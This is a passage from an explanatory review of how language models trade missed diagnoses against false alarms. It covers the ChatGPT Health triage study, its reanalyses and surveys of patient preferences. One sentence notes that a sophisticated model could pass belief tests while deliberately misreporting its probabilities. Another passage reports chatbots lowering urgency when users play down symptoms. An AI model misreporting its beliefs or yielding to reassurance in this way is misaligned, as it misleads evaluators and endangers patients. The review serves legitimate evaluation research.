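The question format also affects how well a model's stated ranking matches its choices. In the values study, Mahajan and colleagues found that one large Llama model's stated ranking correlated at only about 0.2 with its choices when it had to pick a winner in every abstract comparison. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to pick, which removed its weakest preferences from the ranking.

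In 4 of the 16 combinations of model and disease, though, at least one kind of self-report matched more of the model's decisions than the inferred error weights did. For Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, the patient-specific reports matched 68% of decisions and the inferred weights only 49.5%. This can happen because the weights are fitted to maximise the probability of the decisions under the logit formula, not the number of matches. Three of these four combinations involved Llama, which also suggests that the formula describes its decisions poorly.

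### Are the stated probabilities real beliefs?

The procedure assumes that a model acts on the probability it states, but that probability could have little connection to the model's decision. A companion paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), tests this assumption on the same four diseases and four models, with 200 patients per disease.

The first test is whether a model's stated probability reflects everything relevant it has picked up about the patient. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each and then diagnoses half of them as ill. If 30% of that half turn out to be ill, but only 10% of the rest, the decisions must have drawn on information that the stated 20% left out. All 16 combinations of model and disease failed, though the failures were small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the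 error in predicting who was ill by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with high effort, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal effort and 15% for Llama. Recalibrating the probabilities did not help.

The second test is whether decisions shift towards actions that suit a sick patient as the stated risk rises. The researchers sorted patients into five groups by stated risk and compared decisions from each group to the next. Decisions clearly shifted this way in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with no change between some groups. In the remaining one, Llama's decisions on fever shifted the wrong way.

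Yamin and colleagues prove that no one can test for more than these two conditions without seeing a model's internals or making assumptions about what it values. On the cases tested, a model that meets both is indistinguishable from a roughly rational agent that believes the number. They describe passing as closer to failing to disprove the belief than to proving it, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting.

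This limit matters a great deal for cost ratios, because a ratio is accurate only if the stated probabilities are on the right scale, and the tests can show only that they are informative. A model that always stated half the risk it acted on would pass both tests, because the halved numbers would contain the same information and rise in the same order. But if it acted at 30% and reported 15%, the procedure would give it a ratio of 5.7 instead of 2.3.

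#### Noise, repetition and wording

Random variation in the answers had little effect on the inferred miss-to-false-alarm ratio. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same probability question, the answers typically varied by 9 to 11 percentage points, which is a lot when the threshold may be near 10%. Yet replacing each single answer with the average of five changed the ratio by a median of only 1.9%. Adding noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% of their value changed the median ratios by at most 2.5%. Random errors largely cancel out over many patients. Neither check could detect a consistent overstatement or understatement, which would not cancel out.

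Wording had a larger effect. When the team included a set of costs in the probability question, the stated probabilities moved by 11 to 22 percentage points, most for Llama, so the main analysis uses the question without costs. Using the probabilities from the question with costs changed the inferred miss-to-false-alarm ratio by a median of 0.12 to 0.20 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 0.59 for Llama.

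#### Does confidence drive the decision, or reflect it?

A stated probability might also partly reflect the model's inclination to act. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer exam and trivia questions and rate their confidence before telling them that they could withdraw an answer. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and wording, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model kept its answer than of whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

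That gap alone proves little, because a model that withdraws answers below some confidence level would produce one even if its confidence reflected only how likely its answers were to be correct. Kumaran therefore compared stated confidence with a second measure, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer. The part of stated confidence that the second measure did not account for still predicted withdrawal (a median AUROC of 0.64 in the four models without extended reasoning) but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49).

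If stated disease risks behave the same way, a model inclined to refer patients would state higher risks. Its threshold would then look higher than it is, and the procedure would understate the weight the model gives to misses. This is a conjecture, because a model's confidence in its own answer is different from the probability that a patient is ill.

Other evidence supports separating a model's beliefs from its preferences. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of logistic curve to study when GPT-4o declines to answer trivia questions. GPT-4o answered when its confidence, calculated from its answer probabilities, exceeded about 77%. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining scores zero, an agent should answer when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). GPT-4o therefore behaved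 as if a wrong answer lost about 3.3 times as many points as a right one gained. The prompt had told it to play safe, so this ratio does not show how it behaves by default.

Kumaran and colleagues then manipulated confidence directly by strengthening or weakening the internal activity associated with high confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest. About two-thirds of the effect came through changes in confidence, and about a quarter through changes in how the model acted on a given level of confidence. Confidence therefore seems to drive these decisions, though the researchers could not change it without also somewhat changing the decision rule.

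### Costs for a model that is only partly consistent

The four models departed from their fitted rules in 18% to 39% of cases. If those departures are random, the ratio still describes a real tendency. But a model could instead weight errors differently for different patients. For example, it might treat a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm for chest pain but only twice as bad for headaches, which gives thresholds of 5% and 33%. A single ratio fitted to all its decisions would fall somewhere in between and describe neither group.

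Fitting each complaint separately would expose this, as long as each group has enough cases. But if the error weights can differ for every patient, some set of weights will fit any decisions, so the fit explains nothing. The companion paper therefore does not let the weights depend on the patient's details.

A deeper obstacle is that behaviour depends on both an agent's preferences and how well it acts on them, and observers see only the behaviour. A model that refers patients whose risk is above 15% may weigh a missed case 5.7 times as heavily as a false alarm and act sensibly on that weighting, or it may weigh both errors equally and be bad at turning risks into decisions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that when an agent's rationality is unknown, neither observing more decisions nor preferring the simplest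 explanation can settle which account is right. An agent that competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like one that has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst way to achieve it, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

An observer therefore has to assume something about how the agent makes mistakes. The logit formula assumes that a model tends to choose the best action according to its own error weights, and that it makes mistakes that are serious by those weights less often than minor ones. This is reasonable for random slips. If a model instead reacts to something irrelevant, such as a patient's casual tone, the fit may wrongly attribute the reaction to how the model weighs missed cases against false alarms.

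A model with a 15% threshold sends the same people to hospital whichever description is true, but the difference matters to someone trying to change the model. Telling it to give misses more weight should help if its decisions follow from how it weighs errors, but may do little if it is bad at turning risks into decisions.

Yamin and colleagues ran a more practical test, using the inferred error weights to predict how much each model would improve when instructed to apply a particular set of weights. These improvements had played no part in the fit, and their correlation with the predictions was 0.56. The inferred weights therefore capture a tendency stable enough to be useful for prediction, even in models that often depart from them.

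## Emergency triage by chatbots: the defaults that were found

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, has the most closely studied default. Three research teams drew different conclusions from the same test of it. One concluded that the product missed too many emergencies, another that it missed them largely because of how it weighted errors, and a third that the format of the test had produced much of the result.

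### The original test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested ChatGPT Health through its ordinary web page, starting two days after the product launched. The researchers wrote 30 patient scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added measurements such as vital signs and blood results. They entered each of these 60 written cases, or vignettes, 16 times to cover every combination of four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether friends or family had played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. Each of the 960 answers came from a new conversation.

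The prompt required the chatbot to pick one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians independently chose the correct letters from clinical guidelines and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). Half of the vignettes, which the team called edge cases, had two acceptable neighbouring letters. The other half had a single correct letter, and the table shows ChatGPT Health's results on those.

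| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The chatbot missed 33 of the 64 emergencies, each time advising a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. Its explanations often mentioned the danger. For a man with worsening asthma, it pointed out that his raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor ventilation, but discounted this because he could still speak in full sentences.

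The 64 emergency answers came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. According to the study's published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected to the small sample. The team then tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection), and the chatbot recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across all six scenarios, the miss rate is 17% (33 of 192). The reviewer remarked that the model seemed to do better in emergencies than the paper had first suggested, and that 960 answers overstated the size of the test because most of the added details hardly changed the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the 52% miss rate from the first two scenarios. They think the chatbot recognises classic presentations but misses emergencies where the danger lies in how the illness will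 progress. That is plausible, though two scenarios are weak evidence for a general rule. The textbook tests also took place on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main ones, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

### What the 35% figure means

The study's abstract reports that the worst failures came at the extremes, giving "35%" for non-urgent cases and "48%" for emergencies. These figures are easy to mistake for failure rates. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) did so, calling the system most error-prone in non-urgent (35%) and emergency (48%) scenarios. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns* made the opposite mistake, reporting that 64.8% of patients with no genuine risk were told to seek immediate care.

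Both percentages in the abstract are accuracy rates. ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in 45 of the 128 non-urgent answers and over-triaged the other 83. Most of those 83 answers recommended a routine appointment, one level above the correct advice, and none recommended the emergency department. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported this correctly.

According to the supplementary tables, the chatbot over-triaged minor complaints 34% of the time when the message included measurements and 95% of the time when it didn't. For a mild sore throat, it advised staying at home in all 16 runs that included a negative strep test and a normal white-cell count, but in only 3 of the 16 that gave symptoms alone. Most people who type symptoms into a chatbot have no test results, so the 95% rate is closer to what they would encounter. Some of these false alarms are easy to defend. In one of the four non-urgent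 scenarios, a young adult had bright red rectal bleeding, and 31 of 32 answers advised seeing a doctor.

A single weighting of missed cases against false alarms describes this behaviour poorly. The chatbot leaned towards caution when choosing between "stay at home" and "see a doctor". When the choice was between "see a doctor soon" and "go to the emergency department", it chose the emergency department for 22% of the patients who could have waited a day or two, but failed to choose it for 52% of those who could not. The rest of the dispute is about this second choice.

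### Reassuring relatives and crisis banners

ChatGPT Health changed its advice more often when the message mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms. In edge cases, 32 of 240 answers with such a remark differed from the chatbot's answer to the plain version of the vignette, compared with 8 of 240 without one. This is a raw odds ratio of about 4.5. The published odds ratio of 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between scenarios.

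Health Tech World overstated this finding when it reported that the chatbot was nearly 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 changes that followed a relative's remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In urgent and emergency cases with a single correct letter, under-triage was 13% with the remark and 18% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

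Other models can be more vulnerable to reassuring remarks. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on the ketoacidosis case without measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all 8 runs without a reassuring remark, but in only 1 of 8 with one. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16 runs.

Race, sex and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect on ChatGPT Health's advice, but the test was too small to rule one out. The data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients between 8 percentage points lower and 14 points higher than for white patients.

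Ramaswamy and colleagues also counted how often the product displayed a banner with 988, the number of the US suicide and crisis line. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 runs that described only his symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal blood results. In Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author Girish Nadkarni calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

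The supplement's counts support "erratic" better than "inverted". The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) to patients who had a method in mind and in 23 of 96 (24%) to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. All 23 came from a single scenario. The patient at lowest risk, who had only passive thoughts of death, got it in 2 of 32 answers (6%). In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers wrote that they found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. A banner that disappears when a patient adds a normal blood test result is still a serious fault, and no weighting of missed cases against false alarms would explain it.

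### Weighting or knowledge

A chatbot that keeps an emergency patient at home may have failed to detect the danger, or detected it but applied a high threshold for acting on it. In July 2026, Yamin and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by reanalysing the same vignettes. They reduced the four lettered answer options to one question, whether the patient needs the emergency department now, and dropped the 384 answers to vignettes where the physicians had accepted either C or D. That left 576 cases, of which 64 were emergencies.

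On these cases, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and raised false alarms for about 10% of non-emergency patients. The other models in the main comparison were GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, all at high reasoning effort. With no trade-off specified, they caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

The supplementary tables break down the 10%. About 50 of the 512 non-emergency answers recommended the emergency department, 35 for patients who needed a doctor within 24–48 hours and 15 for patients who could wait between a day and a few weeks. The product's false alarms were therefore for people who were already fairly unwell.

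At that operating point, the product produced 33 misses and about 50 false alarms. A hypothetical model with the worst figures in the other models' ranges, catching 94% of emergencies and raising false alarms on 28% of non-emergencies, would produce 4 misses and about 143 false alarms. It would avoid 29 misses but add 93 false alarms, so it would be better for anyone who considers a miss more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm. But one case in nine in the test set was an emergency, which is unusually high. If one user in a hundred had an emergency and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be more than about 40 times as bad as a false alarm for the hypothetical model to be better. A health service with crowded emergency departments could then reasonably prefer the product to that model, though not to one near the best end of both ranges.

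#### The evidence from ranking

The argument that weighting causes the misses depends on how well the models' stated risks ranked the patients. Yamin and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, including for GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health at the time. GPT-5-mini could not have ranked the patients so well if it had failed to identify any danger in the asthma attack or the ketoacidosis. With such a ranking, a lower threshold would catch most of the emergencies, so the misses seem to arise after the risk estimate, when the system applies a threshold for how much risk justifies a trip to hospital.

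The ranking task was easier than those AUROCs suggest. Of the 512 non-emergencies, 288 were patients who could stay at home or wait weeks, and a model needs little skill to rate them as less urgent than someone in ketoacidosis. If a model ranked every emergency above all 288, an overall AUROC of 0.95 would correspond to about 0.89 against the remaining 224, the patients a triage nurse might confuse with emergencies. That is still good, but the emergencies come from the same two scenarios as before, so the result shows that the models recognise these two conditions and provides little evidence about others.

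#### Defaults across 18 configurations

For a broader test, Yamin and colleagues expanded the original 960 cases to 1,248 by adding the 128 textbook emergencies and 160 cases from the extra scenarios on suicidal thoughts. They also widened the definition of an emergency to include patients for whom the physicians had accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours. This raised the number of emergencies to 640, but the physicians would have allowed 448 of those patients to wait a day.

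The AUROCs were lower on this set, from 0.88 to 0.94 for the models in the main comparison. The paper also reports an operating point with 42% of emergencies caught and 8% false alarms. The caption attributes this point to GPT-5-mini, though the figures fit ChatGPT Health's published answers. Either way, the original physicians considered most of the answers behind the 58% of "misses" acceptable, so that figure is not alarming by itself.

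The team used all 1,248 cases to infer default cost ratios for six models, two each from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families, at three reasoning settings each (18 configurations). The defaults all favoured avoiding misses, with a weighting that ranged from moderate to strong. For most configurations, a single ratio reproduced 80% to 100% of the decisions. This was a closer fit than the same method had achieved on diagnosis, perhaps because the models could not defer here.

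None of the 18 models, including GPT-5-mini, leaned towards avoiding false alarms. This seems to conflict with the description of ChatGPT Health as a system that puts resources before safety. Both findings can be true, because a model that gives low risk estimates can miss many emergencies even if it weights missed cases heavily. OpenAI's hidden instructions may also have made ChatGPT Health more reluctant to recommend emergency care than the model is without them.

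The reanalysis also asked a different question. It had the models answer yes or no to going to the emergency department immediately, while the original test offered "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" as an alternative. Not sending someone to hospital is less drastic when they will still see a doctor within two days, so a system that weighs missed cases against false alarms the same way in both tests could reasonably send fewer people in the original one. This difference may explain some of the gap between the product's 48% and the other models' 94% to 100%.

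#### The product fell below the curve

Yamin and colleagues caution that a preference for fewer false alarms can only move a system along its ROC curve, and ChatGPT Health fell below the curve produced by GPT-5-mini's risk estimates. At the same false-alarm rate, those estimates would have caught more emergencies.

On a textbook ROC curve with an AUROC of 0.95, where risk scores follow the usual bell shapes, a system with 10% false alarms should catch about 85% of emergencies. A system that caught only 48% because its alarm threshold was set high should have a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The product's catch rate fits a high threshold, but its false-alarm rate fits a much lower one. Actual curves differ from the textbook shape, and they are jagged with so few distinct emergencies, but the shape of the curve is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The gap was considerably smaller on the expanded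 set.

The paper suggests that the product may not have followed any single consistent weighting. It might have applied one standard to ketoacidosis and another to asthma, or reacted to reassuring details such as a patient who can speak in full sentences. If so, the failure lies in how the system turns risk into advice, and the weighting is only one part of that process. A result from GPT-5-mini fits this explanation. When told to count a miss as five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, it caught about 50% more emergencies without raising more false alarms, whereas changing only the threshold would normally have raised more.

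Researchers also cannot repeat the test, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues studied is no longer accessible and OpenAI has not disclosed its exact configuration. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that the company announced a new space for medical records, called Health in ChatGPT, in July 2026. GPT-5-mini is only a stand-in for the old product, but a reasonable one, because its decisions matched the product's published answers more often than those of any other model in the study.

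### How the answer format changed the results

David Fraile Navarro and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney questioned the test because its prompts required the chatbot to answer with one letter, ask no questions and use only the information in the message. People who consult a chatbot do not normally give it such instructions. The researchers ran the original 60 vignettes, without the added details, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not include ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia.

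The models received each vignette in several formats. These included the original prompt, word for word, and a rewrite with the same facts in a patient's own style. One version of the rewrite let the models answer in free text, and another asked for a single letter. The table gives the number of misses on the four emergency vignettes. Two AI judges converted the free-text answers into letters, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

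| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free text | Six models, patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
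| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The same six models missed 17%, 50% or 21% of emergencies, depending on how the researchers asked and how they scored the reply. Accuracy over all 60 vignettes varied only from 79% to 84%. When the researchers kept the original wording and removed only the instructions about how to answer, overall accuracy hardly changed, but misses on the emergency vignettes rose from 17% to 35%. Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden this increase.

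#### What the free-text misses were

In every free-text "miss", the judges scored the advice as C, a doctor within 24–48 hours, although the models had recommended faster care. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically said that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. For asthma without measurements, they advised going to an urgent-care clinic or emergency department within hours. The judges chose C because the four-letter scale has no option for "today" and they had been told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it.

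An answer such as "Go now if your ketones are high" defers the decision by making it depend on a fact the chatbot does not have. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers tied their advice to missing information in this way, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. Counting a conditional answer as a refusal to send the patient in makes the chatbot look more tolerant of missed cases than it is, which biases any estimate of how it weighs them against false alarms. How safe the advice is depends on whether the patient can and does carry out the check, which no one measured.

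A physician on the team, who did not know the judges' labels, reviewed a sample of 24 answers and rated the two free-text misses in it as appropriate and safe. One doctor's view of two answers is weak evidence. But on the 15 most contested answers, the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the official range only 6 times, so some of what the benchmark counts as chatbot error is disagreement among doctors.

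#### Format does not push in one direction

In an earlier experiment with their own cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had found the reverse. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered answer and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to 25 of 25, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that natural conversation improves triage. After the larger experiment, they withdrew that general claim and narrowed the title.

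The current version also acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it, because the models produced a fresh answer for each format. The results show that measured miss rates are sensitive to format, but they do not establish that the models' underlying judgement is sound.

#### How much this explains about ChatGPT Health

The free-text result cannot explain ChatGPT Health's 33 misses, because the product answered in letters and no judge had to interpret its prose. Under the same prompt, it missed 52% of these emergencies, while the six other models missed 17%. The product missed only 1 of 4 on the plain versions of the vignettes, but this understates its tendency to miss emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the plain versions are the fair comparison, yet in the asthma vignette without measurements, ChatGPT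 Health chose the emergency department in only 1 of 16 runs, and that run happened to use the plain version.

The stronger objection is to the asthma case, where the Macquarie team's physician did not agree that immediate emergency care was the only defensible answer. The patient has wheezed for 12 hours and used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief, but can speak in full sentences. The patient also has raised carbon dioxide and reduced peak flow, which Ramaswamy and colleagues consider signs of impending respiratory failure. If seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours were acceptable in this case, the product's misses would fall from 33 to 5, all in ketoacidosis, or 3% of the 160 remaining emergency answers.

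The objection is more convincing for the version without measurements. That message gives no carbon dioxide level or peak flow, yet the correct answer stayed the same, and most of the other models also chose C. When the message included the measurements, the six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health chose it in 3 of 16.

### Replies from OpenAI and the original team

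OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection" of the product's "performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while it worked on safety and reliability.

The frequent conditional answers in the Macquarie experiment support the first part of this. A test that stops after one message ends the exchange where many models would ask for more information. But OpenAI's statement included no miss rate from actual conversations, and longer exchanges do not always help. In the SIM-UT simulations, chatbots that had judged the urgency correctly often lowered their assessment when the user played down the symptoms.

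A peer reviewer raised a similar objection before Ramaswamy and colleagues published their study. The *Peer Review File* shows that the reviewer called the prompts unrepresentative of real patients and suggested open-ended answers. The team replied that they had tested no other wording, and that requiring a letter as the answer made the scoring reproducible and avoided subjective interpretation. They conceded that this might suppress hedging and added it to the paper's limitations. They also argued that real errors were probably at least as frequent as their results showed, because real messages are less complete than a physician's vignette.

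Later evidence supports part of that defence, because the judges had trouble with free text, the problem the study was designed to avoid. The lower-bound argument is weaker. When the Macquarie team reworded the vignettes as a patient might, kept all the facts and asked for a letter, accuracy rose slightly, from 82% to 84%. Informal language alone did no harm, so the argument depends on real patients leaving out facts or getting them wrong. Such omissions and errors can have a large effect. Healthcare Brew mentions an earlier British study in which general-purpose chatbots triaged users incorrectly most of the time, and the physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, calls real-world triage the decisive test for such tools.

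### What survives the three analyses

The 52% figure fairly describes 64 answers, but it is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in general. The best-supported finding about the product is much narrower. In 13 of 16 runs, it did not send a patient with worsening asthma and abnormal measurements to emergency care, whereas six other models given the same prompt sent him every time.

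A part of the original study that drew little attention gives better evidence that ChatGPT Health generally leans towards less urgent care. For 24 vignettes from 12 scenarios, the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. These cases cover a far wider range of illness than asthma and ketoacidosis, including suspected appendicitis, a possible blood clot in the leg and a bleeding ulcer. Since both answers were acceptable, the choice depends less on medical knowledge than on how the system weighs a day's delay against a needless emergency visit. However, ChatGPT Health was forced to answer with a letter, and neither reanalysis reports how often other models choose the more urgent letter in the same cases, so the lean may not be peculiar to this product.

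Its size is unknown because nobody collected ChatGPT Health's own risk estimates before that version disappeared. The product attached a confidence score to each answer, but the score measured confidence in the chosen letter, and did not predict whether that letter was right once the researchers allowed for the vignette's difficulty. Confidence was also a poor warning in the psychiatric triage test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, where the 15 chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

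Evidence beyond these vignettes also shows that defaults differ between systems. The chatbots in the psychiatric test tended to over-triage, whereas ChatGPT Health tended to under-triage at the emergency boundary. A comparison of newer models on respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

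Weighting alone does not explain those differences, though. If Grok missed more cases because it gave more weight to avoiding false alarms, it should have raised fewer of them. But it over-triaged 7.3% of all the questions, against 5.3% for ChatGPT-5.5. Grok made more errors of both kinds on these questions, which suggests a difference in skill. The high AUROCs on the ChatGPT Health vignettes therefore do not show that chatbots in general distinguish urgent cases well enough and only need a different threshold.

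## What patients and clinicians would trade

Whether a chatbot sends too many or too few people to hospital depends on how people want to balance missed cases against false alarms. Researchers have asked patients and clinicians about this balance, and have also inferred it from clinicians' decisions, as Yamin and colleagues did for language models. The resulting weightings of missed cases against false alarms range from about 6:1 to more than 4,000:1. Much of that range reflects real differences between diseases, but some of it comes from how researchers asked.

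### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask people the highest miss rate they would accept. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, asked this at an emergency medicine conference. The question is quick to answer, but it leaves out false alarms, so someone can answer "as close to zero as possible" without saying how many healthy people should spend a night in hospital to achieve that.

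Such an answer is also easy to convert wrongly, because it gives the average risk among patients sent home, while the action threshold depends on the riskiest patient the doctor would discharge. Suppose a doctor accepts that 1% of the chest-pain patients sent home will have a heart attack. If the doctor sends home 90 patients with a risk of 0.5% and 10 with a risk of 5.5%, the average is 1%, but the threshold is at least 5.5%. The ratio is therefore at most 17:1, rather than the 99:1 implied by a threshold of 1%.

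A discrete choice experiment makes the price explicit. Respondents choose repeatedly between two options that differ in several features, such as accuracy, cost and waiting time, and a statistical model works out how much weight each feature carried. Dividing one weight by another gives a rate of exchange. If people treat one percentage point of sensitivity as worth k points of specificity, their cost ratio is

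r = k × (1 − π)/π

where π is the prevalence. The method assumes that respondents take in all the features and that enough of one can always make up for a loss of another. In its usual form it also assumes that each extra point is worth as much as the last.

Dennison, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-based innovations in cancer screening and diagnosis*, used this method with 1,202 UK adults. Two of their six features were the number of people, out of every 100 assessed, whose cancer risk a test would overestimate and the number whose risk it would underestimate. The paper calls these specificity and sensitivity, so 5 underestimates per 100 people become a sensitivity of 95%. But sensitivity is the share of high-risk people whom the test correctly identifies, so if 25 of the 100 are at high risk and the test underestimates 5 of them, sensitivity is 80%. Counting both errors per 100 people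 does have an advantage, because the ratio of their weights shows how many overestimates respondents would accept to avoid one underestimate, without needing the prevalence. Respondents gave underestimates more weight, so their ratio is above 1:1.

In a tipping-point design, the researcher fixes the benefit and increases the harm, such as the number of false alarms, until the respondent refuses. This gives the ratio of harm to benefit that each individual will accept, whereas the standard choice model gives an average for a group. The design works only if the harm goes high enough to make people refuse, and if people respond to the numbers and not just to the word "cancer".

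### The same question for patients and professionals

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked patients and professionals the same tipping-point question about CT colonography. This bowel scan looks for cancer and for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. A positive scan leads to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The analysis covered 72 patients over 55, who had come to a teaching hospital for scans unrelated to cancer, and 50 professionals (25 doctors, 20 radiographers and 5 nurses).

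Participants chose between a standard scan, which found 85% of cancers and cleared 95% of people without cancer, and an enhanced scan, which found 95% of cancers but cleared fewer people without cancer. Among 5,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer, the enhanced scan would find one more cancer than the standard scan. The number of extra false alarms it would cause started at 250 and rose in steps to 4,250. A second set of questions dealt with polyps, which a quarter of the people screened would have.

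Finding one more case means missing one fewer, so the largest number of extra false alarms a person would accept to find it is the number they consider as bad as one missed case.

| Group and condition | Median fall in specificity accepted | Extra false alarms per extra case found | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, cancer | 85 points | 4,250 | 0.02% |
| Professionals, cancer | 25 points | 1,250 | 0.08% |
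| Patients, polyps | 55 points | 22 | 4% |
| Professionals, polyps | 15 points | 6 | 14% |

The patients' figure for cancer is a minimum, because 4,250 false alarms was the highest number offered. The professionals' figure is also approximate, because someone who accepts 1,250 false alarms and refuses the next number offered, 2,250, could have a limit anywhere between the two. The polyp ratios are somewhat too high because Boone and colleagues applied the fall in specificity to all 5,000 people, although only the 3,750 without polyps can have a false alarm. Counting only those 3,750 gives ratios of 16.5 for patients and 4.5 for professionals, or thresholds of about 6% and 18%.

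#### How far to believe the cancer ratios

The cancer ratios are about 200 times the polyp ratios, but participants' choices differed much less. Patients gave up about one and a half times as much specificity for cancer as for polyps (85 points compared with 55). The rest of the gap comes from prevalence, because ten points of sensitivity find 1 extra cancer but 125 extra people with polyps. If participants reacted mainly to the percentages, this method would produce a very large ratio for any rare disease, much as Youden's index does. Boone and colleagues tried to prevent this by also showing the counts, as numbers and as 5,000 coloured tally marks. That makes the problem less likely, but no one has tested whether the ratio changes with the prevalence in the question.

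Participants learned that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 1 of 500 people. They may not have noticed that, at this rate, accepting 4,250 needless colonoscopies for each extra cancer found also means accepting eight or nine perforations.

Someone with a ratio of 4,250:1 should even prefer to skip the scan and go straight to colonoscopy. If colonoscopy misses no cancers, giving one to all 5,000 people would catch the 1.5 cancers that the standard scan misses on average. It would also add about 4,740 needless procedures, or 3,160 for each extra cancer found. That is fewer than the 4,250 this person would accept, but more than the professionals' 1,250. Some patients might well choose colonoscopy for everyone, but it was not among the options.

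Still, other research has also found a high ratio for cancer. Boone and colleagues cite an earlier mammography study in which women accepted 500 false alarms to avoid one missed cancer, a threshold of 0.2%.

The difference between patients and professionals is large in both scenarios, but profession may not fully explain it. Every patient was over 55, and 49 of the 50 professionals were younger than that. The professionals also had more education and about twice the income. It would be better to compare patients with professionals of the same age, who have a similar risk of bowel cancer.

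### People who refused to trade

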